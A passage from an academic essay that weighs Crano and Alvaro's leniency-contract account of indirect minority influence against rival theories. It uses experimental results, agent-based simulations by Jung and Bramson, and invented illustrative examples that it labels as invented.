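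A 1997 study by McLeod and colleagues, cited by Wood, fits both explanations. Minorities had influence when they expressed their views in settings such as face-to-face meetings, where dissent can have negative consequences for the dissenter. This seems to favour commitment, but someone who dissents in person is also harder to overlook.

Persistent dissent is hard to reconcile with the idea of a bargain. A surgeon who raises the same criticism every month does not seem to have accepted that the department will never change. Colleagues might still listen politely because they are sure of winning. In that case, their leniency depends on their own confidence and requires no agreement from the dissenter.

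### Observed and inferred steps

The experiments support some steps of the model much more strongly than others. The table separates what the researchers measured from what they assumed.

| Step in the model | Evidence from the experiments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The audience sees the speaker as one of its own | The researchers told participants which group the source came from | Set by the researchers |
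| The audience pays attention | Participants recalled the message (1996) | Observed |
| The audience does not derogate the speaker | Participants judged the in-group minority more favourably (1997) | Observed |
| The audience does little counterarguing | Participants counterargued the in-group minority's message less strongly (1997) | Observed |
| Both sides accept that the minority will not prevail | None; this is how Alvaro and Crano interpret the audience's behaviour | Inferred |
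| The audience accepts claims that it does not reject | None; Alvaro and Crano take this from Gilbert's theory | Inferred |
| Pressure spreads to a linked attitude | The two attitudes correlated and lay close together on the map | Link observed, spreading inferred |
| The related attitude changes and the focal attitude does not | Participants reported both attitudes | Observed |

The order of events is also partly an inference. In the first experiment, the in-group minority drew weaker counterarguments and changed attitudes to gun control, but this doesn't show that the weaker counterarguments caused the attitude change. Wood reviews research on whether people's thoughts about a message cause attitude change in ordinary persuasion. Romero and colleagues in 1996, and Killeya and Johnson in 1998, manipulated those thoughts directly and found that people's attitudes changed accordingly. A few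 other studies found that attitudes can also shape thoughts, so Wood allows that the thoughts people report may sometimes be justifications for a judgement they have already made.

Leniency adds a further complication, because politeness could affect what people report. A student might have many doubts about a fellow student's argument but keep the harsher ones to herself. She would then seem to have counterargued less, even though she had resisted the message just as much.

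An experiment could test this by manipulating counterarguing directly. Researchers could ask some students to write down every flaw they can find in the in-group minority's message. If the message works because students usually argue against it only weakly, these students' attitudes to gun control should hardly change. Researchers could give other students an out-group minority's message along with a distracting task that makes objections harder to think up. Those students' attitudes to gun control should then change, even though they have no reason to be lenient.

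Researchers need a different test for whether pressure spreads from one attitude to another. A conservative argument from fellow students might make someone feel slightly more conservative in general, or make her think the campus is more conservative than it had seemed. Either could change her view of gun control without any specific link between that issue and gay soldiers. To separate these explanations, researchers could use the map to choose a third issue that also divides conservatives from liberals but lies far from gay soldiers. A general shift to the right would change attitudes to the third issue too, whereas pressure that spreads through specific links should barely affect them.

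## Does the audience later come round on the main issue?

The leniency contract also predicts what happens after the first shift. A surgeon who still supports an operation but has become more favorable to second opinions now holds two attitudes that fit together less well than before. In theory, the surgeon then adjusts one of them to restore the fit, a process called cognitive rebalancing. The surgeon may become less favorable to second opinions again, leaving the dissenter with no lasting effect, or may come to oppose the operation, as the dissenter originally argued.

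Alvaro and Crano expect the focal attitude to change later only if the indirect change is large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a surgeon rates the operation at +2 and second opinions at −2, and that these ratings are in balance. If the message moves second opinions to −1.5, the mismatch is half a point, which most people could tolerate. If it moves them to +1, the mismatch is three points, and one of the two attitudes may have to change.

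In the leniency contract, people refuse to move on the focal issue because they hold that attitude firmly, whereas the related attitude has just proved easy to change. If the two conflict, one would expect the related attitude to change back rather than the focal attitude to follow it. Crano and Alvaro need to explain why an attitude that withstood the dissenter's arguments would later change to match a related attitude that has only just changed.

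Another difficulty is that explanations differ on what causes the imbalance. In Alvaro and Crano's account, the related attitude changes first, and this may then destabilize the network of attitudes. Wood, describing the same experiments, says that thinking about the message unbalances the attitudes and that the related attitude changes as a result. If that change resolves the imbalance, there is no imbalance left to change the focal attitude later. The two accounts therefore predict the same answers straight after the message but different answers a month later.

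### Crano and Chen's evidence

The main experimental evidence for delayed change comes from Crano and Chen's 1998 paper. According to Jung and Bramson, it found that indirect change was associated with later change on the focal issue when an in-group minority made a strong case. The model predicts this pattern, and the restriction to strong messages makes sense because strong arguments should produce the larger indirect shifts that rebalancing requires.

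Researchers close to the work describe its support for rebalancing differently. Alvaro and Crano write that they proposed and found the whole sequence, in which related attitudes shift, the network becomes unstable and the focal attitude moves to restore balance. Jung and Bramson, one of whom was then at Crano's university, accept the association but call the role of rebalancing "a conjecture". Their reading is safer because an experimenter can record that one attitude moved after another, but has to infer that the first change caused the second.

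Careful reading could explain both the immediate shift on the related issue and the later shift on the main one. Wood lists Crano and Chen's paper among studies in which people evaluated a message closely because the issue mattered to a group they belonged to. Someone who reads a strong argument closely may shift on a related issue at once and keep thinking about the main one for days, while someone who skims it will do neither. The two shifts would then be correlated across participants even if neither affected the other. Comparing strong with weak arguments does not rule this out, because a strong argument could change attitudes on the main issue directly but slowly.

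Moscovici's conversion theory already offered an explanation for delayed agreement. In Jung and Bramson's summary, people take time to examine an unpopular view, so they come to agree with it late. They object that the theory does not make clear why delayed change often fails to appear, or why a related attitude should change immediately if thinking takes so long.

The delay might also have more to do with the speaker than the argument. Butera and colleagues explain that researchers began taking delayed measurements partly because people might change more readily once their relationship with the minority had become less salient. A surgeon who turns against the operation in March is visibly siding with an awkward colleague. By autumn the meeting is half forgotten, and the surgeon can hold the same view without siding with anyone. This explanation doesn't require a related attitude to change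 the surgeon's view of the operation.

These explanations imply different patterns among individuals. If people rebalance, their two attitudes should be consistent again by the later measurement, so most people should have either moved on both issues or returned to their original view on both. A surgeon who has lost interest in second opinions should not be turning against the operation. If people have forgotten the dissenter, surgeons could turn against the operation whatever they now think about second opinions.

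A researcher could go further and manipulate the related attitude directly. Everyone would read the same message from an in-group minority. A few days later, half would read a good argument for second opinions and the other half a good argument against them. If changing the related attitude also changes the focal one, the first half should later be more critical of the operation than the second. The study would also need a control group that reads the arguments about second opinions but not the dissenter's message, because an argument for second opinions might make anyone more doubtful about operations.

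Later research has not settled whether the audience comes round on the main issue. Alvaro and Crano claim that indirect change leads to delayed change, citing the 1998 paper and two of Crano's later book chapters. They also list a 2003 study by Tafani and colleagues among studies of delayed minority influence. Since then, research on rebalancing has mostly moved from experiments with participants to computer models.

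### A society of 1,600 agents

Jung and Bramson (2016) used an agent-based model to explore whether small changes in individual minds could add up to a change in what a society regards as normal, which a laboratory experiment with students can hardly show. In this kind of model, a programmer gives many simulated individuals, called agents, a few simple rules and watches what the whole population does. The simulation developed from a conference paper they presented in 2014 (Jung and Bramson, 2014).

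The 1,600 agents sit on a 40-by-40 grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. Each agent has a colour, yellow or blue, and a shape, circle or square, which represent its two attitudes. Yellow stands for the new idea. The consistent combinations are yellow circle and blue square. At the start, 1 percent of the agents are yellow, and half are circles and half are squares, at random.

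In the surgeon example, blue could mean supporting the operation and yellow opposing it, while a circle could mean favouring second opinions and a square opposing them. At the start, 16 of the 1,600 surgeons oppose the operation and about 800 favour second opinions.

In each round, an agent that disagrees with a random neighbour about colour or shape adopts the neighbour's position if most of its neighbours share it (majority influence). Otherwise it changes only its *other* attitude, and only if the neighbour is consistent (indirect minority influence). Under the third rule, cognitive rebalancing, an agent whose colour and shape don't fit together picks one at random and changes it to fit the other.

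Suppose a blue square meets a yellow circle, compares colours and finds that yellow is rare in its neighbourhood. It stays blue but becomes a circle. Its attitudes now clash, so it either becomes a square again or turns yellow, with equal probability. If it turns yellow, it has accepted the idea it had just refused.

Jung and Bramson ran the model with different rules switched on. They stopped a run when all the agents agreed, when nothing could change any more, or after 10,000 rounds.

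| Rules switched on | What happens to the new idea |
|---|---|
| Indirect minority influence | It spreads to about half the population, and individual agents keep changing |
| Indirect minority influence and rebalancing | It spreads to half, and the agents settle into stripes of yellow circles and blue squares |
| Indirect minority influence and majority influence | It soon dies out, and everyone becomes a blue square |
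| All three | Its share swings widely, and it eventually takes over completely or disappears |

With only indirect influence, the new idea stops spreading near half because the rule favours whichever view is in the minority. If yellow became the more common colour, blue would gain the advantage. Under this rule alone, an agent can change colour only after a disagreement about shape, so nobody turns against the operation because of an argument about the operation itself.

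Majority influence changes the result because it acts directly on colour, and yellow starts out heavily outnumbered. Every agent ended up a blue square, and Jung and Bramson were surprised that the population had become consistent even with rebalancing switched off. They attribute this to the minority rule, which lets only consistent agents exert minority influence. They suggest that a consistent minority could therefore help a society reach coherent beliefs even if the minority's own idea dies out.

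Rebalancing helps the new idea survive because agents who abandon it can return to it through a related attitude they still hold. Suppose the blue majority turns a yellow circle blue. The agent is still a circle, so its attitudes clash, and half the time it goes back to yellow. Similarly, a surgeon who has given in to colleagues over the operation might drift back to opposing it because of an unchanged belief in second opinions. But the rule protects a blue square from yellow neighbours just as well, so it makes both sides harder to eliminate.

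### How the 1 percent becomes a quarter

On this basis Jung and Bramson call indirect minority influence combined with rebalancing "a recipe for social change". The new idea sometimes takes over, but it doesn't really start from 1 percent.

About half of the agents start as blue circles, because almost everyone is blue and half of everyone is a circle. In the first round, all of them count as inconsistent under the rebalancing rule, so half become squares and the other half turn yellow. Jung and Bramson report that, on average, 24.25 percent of the population joins the new idea's supporters this way, raising their number from 16 to about 400.

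Persuasion causes very little of that jump. With 1 percent of agents yellow, only about 16 of the 1,600 will pick a yellow neighbour in the first round. Nearly all the new supporters change colour because they were already circles. In the hospital, hundreds of surgeons who had long favoured both the operation and second opinions would suddenly notice a conflict between the two, and half of them would drop the operation before any dissenter spoke to them.

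This starting position is hard to justify for a population in which the old idea has long been normal. If people rebalance, they should have done so before the dissenters arrived, and nearly everyone would already be a blue square. The sixteen dissenters would then have to win their first few hundred supporters by influence.

The size of the jump matters because yellow's share after the first round is a reasonable, though imperfect, guide to how often it takes over. Jung and Bramson varied the starting share of yellow agents and ran the model 500 times, and the proportion of runs in which yellow took over rose roughly in line with the starting share. If the share after the first round were a perfect guide, an idea held by a quarter of the population at that point would win about a quarter of the time.

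Jung and Bramson describe the complete set of rules as unbiased overall, with each side's chance of winning depending on how many supporters it has. This gives a new idea some chance, whereas it has none under majority influence without rebalancing, but a truly rare idea would still usually lose. The simulation shows that an idea can spread against a majority under the model's assumptions, but not how often this happens among people.

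Individual runs are also very unstable. One colour can reach 99.8 percent of the population and still lose, and some runs would need hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish. So when Jung and Bramson tested how much rebalancing matters, they cut off unfinished runs at 10,000 rounds and also counted a run as a success if at least half its agents were yellow at that point. Some of those runs might have turned against yellow if they had continued.

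In that test, rebalancing had to be almost perfectly reliable. The proportion of successful runs fell sharply when agents were even slightly less likely to check their own consistency. Jung and Bramson take this as support for Crano's claim that rebalancing is essential. But the result could equally be a reason to doubt that the process happens in real life, because people put up with mismatched attitudes for years. Students saw no connection between paired issues such as gay soldiers and gun control, so it is unclear how often they would feel any need to reconcile their views on the two.

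Other changes to the set-up made little difference. The new idea did equally well whether its first supporters started out clustered or scattered, because the influence rules soon broke up any cluster. Varying the number of neighbours per agent from 3 to 26 did not noticeably affect its chances either.

The simulation also leaves out the features of delayed change that most need explaining. An agent can shift on the related attitude and convert on the focal one within a single round, so there is no real delay. Attitudes have only two values, so the model cannot test whether the indirect change has to be sizeable. The model also does not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, although the association Crano and Chen found depended on a strong message. The rebalancing rule chooses at random, so the old attitude and the new one are equally likely to survive. If the attitude that agents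 had held longer always survived, rebalancing would undo every indirect change.

### Later versions

Jung, Bramson and Crano published a further version in 2018. Jung released code for it in April 2026 as *Indirect Minority Influence Model*, so other researchers can now change the assumptions. An obvious first experiment would be to start with nearly everyone as a blue square and see how often the new idea still wins.

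The same three researchers, working with Page and Miller, then built a successor, published in 2021, that replaces the single grid with many kinds of network. Its supplement, *Cultural Drift, Indirect Minority Influence, Network Structure and Their Impacts*, describes runs that start with 20 percent of agents in the minority. The main psychological setting is leniency, the probability that an agent will listen to a consistent in-group minority and change a related attitude. The other is an error rate, the probability that an agent will flip an attitude at random. The researchers did not vary rebalancing, so these runs do not test how much it matters.

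They do give an idea of how lenient a population would have to be. In a group of 20 agents all connected to one another, nothing changed until leniency reached 0.5, meaning that agents gave way to a consistent minority on a related issue at least half the time. In larger networks with a few very well-connected members, the tipping point was between about 0.5 and 0.55. For agents arranged in a ring, it was 0.65 when each had four connections and 0.55 when each had eight or sixteen. That differs from the 2016 model, in which the number of neighbours hardly mattered.

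The outcome also depended on the shape of the network. Where connections were sparse and a few agents had many followers, the minority view spread through those central agents and their followers then adopted it quickly, but the population tended to split into separate camps. With more connections, the two views became about equally common and coexisted. Both outcomes count as social change in the supplement, which requires only that the minority catch up with the majority in numbers. In the 2016 simulation, an idea was a complete success only if every agent adopted it.

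Random error could also produce social change. In the group of 20, error rates between 0.3 and 0.8 changed the majority view rapidly, and in the sparsest network with central agents the tipping point was only 0.1. A minority view can therefore become common in this model either because people are lenient or because they often change their minds at random. If a real society adopted an unpopular view, we could not tell from that alone whether leniency contributed.

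*An Agent-Based Model of Indirect Minority Influence on Social Change*, an entry in the online model library CoMSES, nevertheless describes the 2021 model as validating how indirect minority influence can lead to social change. That is too strong if "validate" means confirming that people behave this way. The programmers wrote the influence rules into the agents, so running the model can show what those rules lead to but not whether people follow them.

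Jung has since applied the idea to innovation at work. Her CoMSES profile, *Jiin Jung*, describes an April 2025 model in which the minorities are workers with different expertise from their colleagues. The simulated organizations adapted fastest to sudden market changes when tolerance was moderate (0.6) and consistency was very low (0.05), whereas the 2016 simulation needed agents who almost never tolerated a mismatch between their attitudes. The two results need not conflict, since adapting quickly to a market is different from converting a majority, and "consistency" may not mean the same thing in both models. But the best setting seems to depend heavily on how the programmer defines success, and only measurements of real people over time could show which setting, if any, is realistic.

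## Which rival theories explain the same results, and where do they disagree?

Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez, whose work helped inspire the leniency contract, came to nearly the opposite view of in-group dissenters. They argue that a dissenter from your own group can be harder to listen to than an outsider, because if you agree with someone from your own group, other people may see you as the same kind of person, and you may see yourself that way too. If they are right, the surgeons might be more open to the patients' campaigner than to their own colleague.

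### The cost of agreeing

Moscovici thought that majorities make people compare answers and minorities make them check the facts. In Mugny and Pérez's dissociation theory, as Butera and colleagues explain, a minority leads people to do both, and its influence depends on whether they can keep the two apart, or "dissociate" them.

Suppose surgeons who criticize the operation have a reputation as cranks. When one of them speaks up at a meeting, a colleague may wonder whether he is right, but also what people would think of her if she agreed. She already shares his job and training, so if she also shared his opinion, little would distinguish her from a crank. If that worries her enough, she never considers the evidence. Agreeing with the campaigner would worry her less, because a surgeon can accept a campaigner's point without becoming a campaigner.

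*The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) describes several experiments that fit this account. In one from 1988, Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens asked Belgian students to rate likeable and dislikeable students, some Belgian and some North African. The participants rated likeable Belgians highest and dislikeable Belgians lowest. So people can be harsher on dislikeable members of their own group than on dislikeable outsiders, although judging someone harshly is not the same as resisting their arguments.

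Mugny, Kaiser and Papastamou did measure influence in a 1983 experiment. They gave Swiss participants a text strongly in favour of foreigners and attributed it to a minority of either Swiss people or foreigners. The participants most hostile to foreigners wanted them to make up about 11 percent of the population, compared with the actual 16 percent. They judged the Swiss minority to be braver, more generous and less aggressive than the foreign one, yet they reacted less negatively to the text when it came from foreigners. This is a problem for the leniency contract because, under that theory, a kind judgement of the speaker is a sign that the message is influencing the listener. But participants who were already friendly to foreigners accepted the text more readily from the Swiss minority.

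People seem more reluctant to agree with dissenters when agreeing implies joining them. In another Swiss experiment, Mugny and Papastamou gave participants a text hostile to foreigners. They led half of them to believe that it was a political platform people had to sign to join the group, and included a membership form. The form made people reject an uncompromising text more strongly, especially those whose views were already close to it, but it increased the influence of a more hesitant text.

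People may even give up an opinion because of who else holds it. In *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) told participants that a minority group they looked down on shared their opinion on an issue. Those who thought the group mattered to how they defined themselves then moved away from that opinion, partly by interpreting the issue differently. This shows that people care about whom they agree with, but not that they find their own group's dissenters more threatening than outsiders.

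### Whose advantage?

The two camps also disagree about what one experiment with Spanish schoolgirls found. Pérez and Mugny (1987) subtitled their report, *Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence*, "When being an outgroup is an advantage", but Alvaro and Crano stress that the in-group minority changed the girls' views on contraception.

Both can be right, because the experiment varied the sex of both the minority that argued for abortion and the majority that opposed it.

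On abortion itself, the minority had less influence when the opposing majority was female. Pérez and Mugny found more influence where identification was less involved, meaning that agreeing had less bearing on which group of women a girl belonged with. Alvaro and Crano likewise report the out-group advantage, in that the text changed views on abortion more when men had written it. The advantage was presumably small, since they also write that the male minority had little influence on either issue.

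Pérez and Mugny found that the minority influenced attitudes to contraception when the minority and the majority were of different sexes. They argue that when the two sides of a disagreement also belong to different groups, people can more easily see the minority's position as distinct and possibly valid.

Some invented figures show how this could fit with Alvaro and Crano's in-group result. Each figure is the size of a shift towards more liberal views on contraception.

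| | Women oppose the text | Men oppose the text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women wrote the text | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Men wrote the text | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Alvaro and Crano report that the text works better on average when women wrote it (0.55 points versus 0.3). Pérez and Mugny report that it also works better when the two sides differ in sex (an average of 0.7 points versus 0.15).

The leniency contract is about people who dissent from their own group's majority. Here, that means the case where women wrote and other women opposed them, but Pérez and Mugny's summary doesn't report indirect influence in that case. If the real results were like the invented ones, the in-group advantage came mostly from girls who saw women arguing against men, and they may simply have sided with the women. The case where men wrote and women opposed them is also hard for Crano and Alvaro's theory to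 explain. An outsider whom the girls' own group contradicts should have little effect, but this is one of the two cases where Pérez and Mugny found indirect influence.

### The pollution study

Pérez and Mugny also ran a smaller experiment, on pollution, which is easy to confuse with the abortion study. In *Categorizacion e influencia minoritaria* (1985), they gave 60 girls aged about 15, at a private school in French-speaking Switzerland, a text that excused industry and blamed pollution on individuals, singling out women for their careless use of cosmetics. They told the girls that either girls or boys of their age had written it. They also said either that it was one pupil's personal view or that a whole class had written it and it represented what girls (or boys) generally thought.

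The researchers measured direct influence with statements that, like the text, blamed individuals or excused industry. They measured indirect influence with statements that blamed industry or excused individuals, and counted a drop in the girls' agreement as influence. The table gives the average shift towards the text's position on a seven-point scale, with 15 girls in each row.

| Source of the text | Direct influence | Indirect influence |
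|---|---|---|
| One girl | +0.40 | +0.13 |
| Girls in general | +0.16 | +0.97 |
| One boy | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Boys in general | −0.18 | +0.68 |

Girls had slightly more direct influence than boys, but the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Their indirect influence showed no reliable difference, and depended instead on whether the text represented a group. A text that represented boys in general moved participants away from its position on the direct statements and towards it on the indirect ones.

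Pérez and Mugny argue that people who can't settle a conflict by agreeing openly keep dealing with it privately, and that this affects their related attitudes. The leniency contract does not easily explain why outsiders had about as much indirect influence as insiders, but the experiment is not a close test of it. The indirect statements were much closer to the message than gun control is to the issue of gay soldiers, since "Industry is to blame" is nearly the reverse of what the text argued. Also, a text that represents girls' general opinion hardly comes from a minority of girls.

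### How embarrassing is it to agree?

Quiamzade, Mugny and others have proposed a way to reconcile these findings. As Butera and colleagues describe it, in-group minorities have more influence when agreeing with them poses little threat to a person's identity, and out-group minorities have more when the threat is high. Feminists could move towards extreme feminists without much embarrassment, so in David and Turner's 1999 study the extremists had influence when they looked like insiders. Pupils at an all-girls school in Spain had more to lose by siding with women who wanted legal abortion, so outsiders did better. (For that result, Butera and colleagues cite another 1985 paper by Pérez and Mugny, in Spanish, on abortion and contraceptives.)

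The proposal is plausible, but in both examples the threat was judged after the results were known. It isn't obvious in advance that an extreme position embarrasses feminists less than abortion embarrasses schoolgirls. The leniency contract has the same weakness.

Threat means a danger to the group in Crano and Alvaro's leniency contract, but a danger to the listener's image in Mugny and Pérez's dissociation theory. A surgeon with a reputation as a crank poses no danger to surgery, but other surgeons would still be embarrassed to agree with him. The leniency contract would therefore predict that they hear him out fairly politely, while dissociation theory would predict that they resist.

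Researchers can create this kind of embarrassment deliberately. Mugny and Pérez describe a 1987 experiment in which Martin divided people into groups by an arbitrary criterion, then said that earlier research had found one group friendly, reliable and intelligent, and the other less so. Minorities from the group with the good reputation had more influence. An out-group minority with the good reputation also had more influence than an in-group minority with an equally good one. Mugny and Pérez suggest that when the out-group had the good reputation, participants were especially keen to distance themselves from their own group's bad one.

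*The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence* reports two experiments that also used trivial groups. In the first, the in-group minority had significantly more influence than the out-group minority. In the second, the in-group minority had the most influence when its own group had a positive image and the other group had a negative one. These results suggest that people favour their own dissenters by default, but a bad reputation can cancel or reverse this preference.

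To favour Mugny and Pérez's dissociation theory over Crano and Alvaro's leniency contract, a study would have to show that stigma makes an in-group critic less influential than an outsider on a related issue. Researchers could tell some surgeons that colleagues who criticize the operation are usually poor surgeons. Dissociation theory would explain the results better if the in-group critic then changed these surgeons' attitudes to second opinions less than the campaigner did, while the surgeons still saw no danger to their profession.

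### Conflict or courtesy?

The theories also disagree about why a dissenter's arguments affect other issues. Crano and Alvaro argue that people don't resist the arguments, out of courtesy, and that the influence can then spread without their noticing. Mugny and Pérez argue that people are in conflict with the dissenter, and that trying to resolve this conflict leads them to a general principle, which they then apply to other issues. In the abortion study, that principle might be that women should control their own bodies, which a girl could find reasonable while still rejecting abortion.

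If courtesy matters, a dissenter who behaves badly should lose influence on related issues, but if conflict matters, the dissenter may keep it. Mugny compared uncompromising minorities with more flexible ones in experiments on subjects such as ecology and the army. According to Butera and colleagues, the flexible minorities generally had more open influence, but both kinds had about the same indirect influence. This favours the conflict account, or at least makes courtesy seem less important, although the experiments were not designed to test how people treat members of their own group.

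Mucchi Faina and Pagliaro (2008) told university students about a minority that wanted to introduce a comprehensive final exam. Some students wrote down good things that might come of meeting this minority, some wrote down bad things, and some wrote down both. No group became more favourable to the exam than the others, but those who wrote down both became more favourable to other measures that would make their courses harder.

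The students who listed both good and bad things changed most, which fits the idea that people are influenced when they struggle with a position. If only leniency mattered, those who listed only good things should have changed most. However, the students were thinking about an encounter with the minority, not the arguments for an exam, so a mixed view of the people may have had a different effect from a mixed view of their arguments.

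An experiment by De Dreu and De Vries (1993) also suggests that a minority has more influence when it is hard to ignore. Students read a proposal for a university admission exam, then rated the source's position and their own. Some had to divide 100 points between the two positions, while others could give each position up to 100 points. When students had to divide the points, a minority had more influence than a majority on a related issue, whether student grants should depend on academic results. Dividing the points put the two positions in direct competition, which is unlikely to encourage leniency toward the minority.

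The best evidence against Mugny and Pérez's account is still the change in students' attitudes to gun control, an issue they did not connect with gay soldiers. Mugny and Pérez could reply that people sometimes use a principle they can't state, but then their account is hard to distinguish from automatic spread.

Distraction would distinguish the two theories better. Suppose surgeons read their colleague's argument while keeping a long number in mind. On Mugny and Pérez's account, the distracted surgeons should change their views on second opinions less, because searching for a principle takes effort. On Crano and Alvaro's account, rejecting a claim takes effort, so distraction should leave the change intact or even increase it, provided the surgeons still take in the argument. Conflict would be the better explanation if distraction removed the effect and if, without distraction, the effect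 appeared mainly in surgeons who could explain what linked the two issues.

### People like us

According to self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, people are influenced by those they see as similar to themselves. We expect to agree with people like us. If a surgeon finds that another surgeon judges the same operation differently, the disagreement needs explaining, and the resulting uncertainty opens her to influence. Disagreement with outsiders doesn't cause this uncertainty.

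Self-categorization theory resembles the leniency contract in that both expect in-group minorities to have more influence than outsiders. But self-categorization theory involves no bargain between majority and minority. It holds that people listen because disagreement within the group makes them unsure, whereas the leniency contract requires nearly the opposite, a majority sure enough of its position to be polite to dissenters.

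In *Studies in self-categorization and minority conversion*, David and Turner (1996) asked whether being in the out-group is an advantage. Butera and colleagues report that people in David and Turner's two studies rejected messages from outsiders both immediately and later, whether the outsiders were a majority or a minority. In-group majorities had more influence on public and immediate responses, while in-group minorities had more on private and delayed ones. However, the in-group's message always fitted what participants already tended to think and the out-group's always opposed it, which may partly explain why outsiders failed to persuade them.

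Butera and colleagues point out two gaps in the theory. It doesn't explain why paying attention to an in-group minority leads to delayed change but paying attention to an in-group majority does not. It also doesn't account for studies in which outsiders had at least as much hidden influence as insiders.

Souchet, Tafani and colleagues (2006), in *Influence sociale selon le statut numérique et l'appartenance sociale de la source*, tested self-categorization theory against conflict elaboration theory, a broader theory that Pérez and Mugny built partly on dissociation theory. They recruited 91 female and 88 male psychology students in Aix-en-Provence for what looked like an opinion survey about drugs. Each student encountered the view of a majority or a minority, either of their own sex or of the other. The researchers covertly measured whether the students changed their minds about which properties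 a substance must have to count as a drug.

Self-categorization theory predicts hidden influence from minorities of the same sex, and conflict elaboration theory predicts it from minorities of the other sex. Only the male minority had hidden influence on women, while minorities of both sexes had it on men. In open answers, men followed only a majority of men, while women followed majorities of either sex. Neither theory predicts all of these results, and neither does the leniency contract, which implies that the women should have been most open to a minority of women. Souchet and colleagues suggest that the results depend on which group dominates the other in society.

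Perhaps the dissenter needs to be partly an insider and partly an outsider. Souchet and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment in which Quiamzade and others varied how many of three characteristics a minority shared with participants. The minority had hidden influence only when it shared one characteristic and differed on two. A minority that shared all three had no hidden influence, although it should be the ideal candidate for leniency. People may find it easy to distance themselves from an outsider who has something in common with them, and still see that outsider as relevant.

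Expectations could explain why dissenting outsiders are sometimes influential. *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* describes simulated work teams with two members from one group and one from another. People responded best when the lone member from the other group was also the one who disagreed. The paper concludes that in mixed teams, dissenting outsiders may have more influence than dissenting insiders. So unexpected disagreement from someone similar doesn't always make people receptive, and it may be unwelcome in a team that has to make a decision.

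Immediate change on the focal issue would favour self-categorization theory over the leniency contract. If a colleague's criticism immediately made surgeons less sure of the operation, and that uncertainty changed their view of it, the change could be explained without a leniency contract. Reports of David and Turner's 1999 study differ on this point. Butera and colleagues say that extreme feminists whom participants saw as insiders had only delayed influence, while Souchet and colleagues report both immediate and delayed influence.

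### How much thought the setting demands

Robin Martin and Miles Hewstone paid less attention to groups and more to how hard people think. In their 2008 source-context-elaboration model, the effect of a majority or minority depends on how much thought the situation calls for. Butera and colleagues describe three levels of thought.

When an issue hardly matters to people, they rely on a rule of thumb, such as that most people are probably right, instead of examining the arguments. They then agree with the majority, but only superficially. When an issue matters a great deal, they examine the arguments whoever makes them, so either a majority or a minority can change their minds. In most experiments, the issue matters moderately. The source can then affect how much people think, and a minority prompts more thought than a majority. Martin, Hewstone and Martin found this pattern in 2007.

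The same researchers found that attitudes people changed in response to a minority resisted opposing arguments better, lasted longer and predicted behaviour better than attitudes they changed in response to a majority. One would expect this if people had thought the matter through, but it is less obvious why the attitudes would be so robust if people had merely failed to object.

The model explains why a minority's arguments sometimes have more effect than a majority's, but it does little to explain why they would change a related attitude and leave the focal one alone. It would be a better explanation than leniency if personal relevance mattered more than group membership. To test this, researchers could give surgeons the same critical message about an operation they never perform, one they perform occasionally and one they perform every week. If a minority had more influence than a majority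 on related issues only for the occasional operation, and surgeons and campaigners were equally influential as the minority, the explanation would be how much people thought about the message, not leniency towards colleagues.

### Keeping an opinion but losing confidence in it

People can become less certain of an attitude without changing their position. A surgeon might support an operation just as strongly after a meeting as before it, but go from being 90 percent sure of that view to 60 percent. A questionnaire that measures only her opinion would show no change.

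Zakary Tormala, Victoria DeSensi and Richard Petty proposed in 2007 that this happens when people suspect they have rejected a minority for a bad reason. In one of their studies, which Butera and colleagues describe, students learned that 86 percent or 14 percent of fellow students supported a new university policy. Students agreed with the policy more when the majority backed it, but were less certain of their own attitudes when only a minority did. A second study found that certainty fell only when people believed they had resisted *because* the source was a minority and thought this was an illegitimate reason. Those people were also easier to persuade later.

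Tormala and DeSensi found in 2009 that people who resist a minority become less certain of their own view, especially when the minority's arguments are strong, because they had expected weak ones. This could explain why Crano and Chen found that delayed change depended on a strong message. On this account, the surgeon holds her position at the meeting, feels slightly uneasy about how she did so, and gives way when she next hears a good argument against the operation, whether or not her view of second opinions has changed.

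The lost-certainty account is therefore a serious rival to cognitive rebalancing, but it explains indirect change less well. It doesn't explain why attitudes to gun control would shift immediately after a message about gay soldiers, unless doubts about one attitude somehow spread to others.

The effect of a message's source also depends on when people learn who it is. Horcajo, Petty and Briñol found in 2010 that when people learned who supported a message before reading it, they thought harder about a minority's message. When they learned this only afterwards, the strength of the arguments made more difference for a majority's message, which suggested more thought about it. The researchers propose that people who have already read the message take the majority's support as a reason to trust their own reactions to it.

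Leniency has to work while people are reading a message, because it consists of not objecting to the arguments as they read. An experimenter could therefore let surgeons read and reject a message before telling them that it came from a small number of colleagues. The surgeons might then become less certain about the operation and be more easily persuaded by a later message. If this happened even though their view of second opinions had never changed, the lost-certainty account would explain the delayed change better than the leniency contract would.

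### Indirect change from majorities

Diane Mackie challenged an assumption shared by many of these theories, that hidden influence comes mainly from minorities. In four experiments published in 1987, participants who believed the United States should maintain a military balance in the Western hemisphere listened to a recorded discussion. One speaker gave four arguments for this position and another gave four equally persuasive arguments against it. Participants then learned that most students held one view and a minority held the other.

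Butera and colleagues report that people who found they disagreed with the majority moved towards its view in private, both on the original statement and on an indirectly related one. The change was still present a week later and was associated with how much they had thought about the majority's arguments. Everyone had heard both sides, so the majority's influence can't have come from having more or better arguments.

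Mackie proposes that people expect others to share their opinions, so they are surprised to find that most people disagree, and the surprise makes them examine the opposing case. A majority's agreement is also some evidence that it is right. People who change their minds for these reasons may well revise related opinions too.

In Mackie's studies, however, the focal attitude changed along with the related one, as in ordinary persuasion. Her results don't refute the leniency contract, but they mean a shift on a related issue is not enough to show leniency. In Alvaro and Crano's third experiment, a majority's message changed only the focal attitude. The results may differ because Mackie's participants thought more about the arguments.

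Conflict elaboration theory predicts that even a majority can produce hidden change while people openly refuse to agree. On a simple factual task, people expect everyone to give the same answer. If a majority's answer differs from their own, people usually go along with it and think no more about it. But if something stops them from going along, such as being told that the majority has fallen for an optical illusion, the disagreement remains unresolved. Butera and colleagues cite evidence that the majority then has hidden influence and a minority does not.

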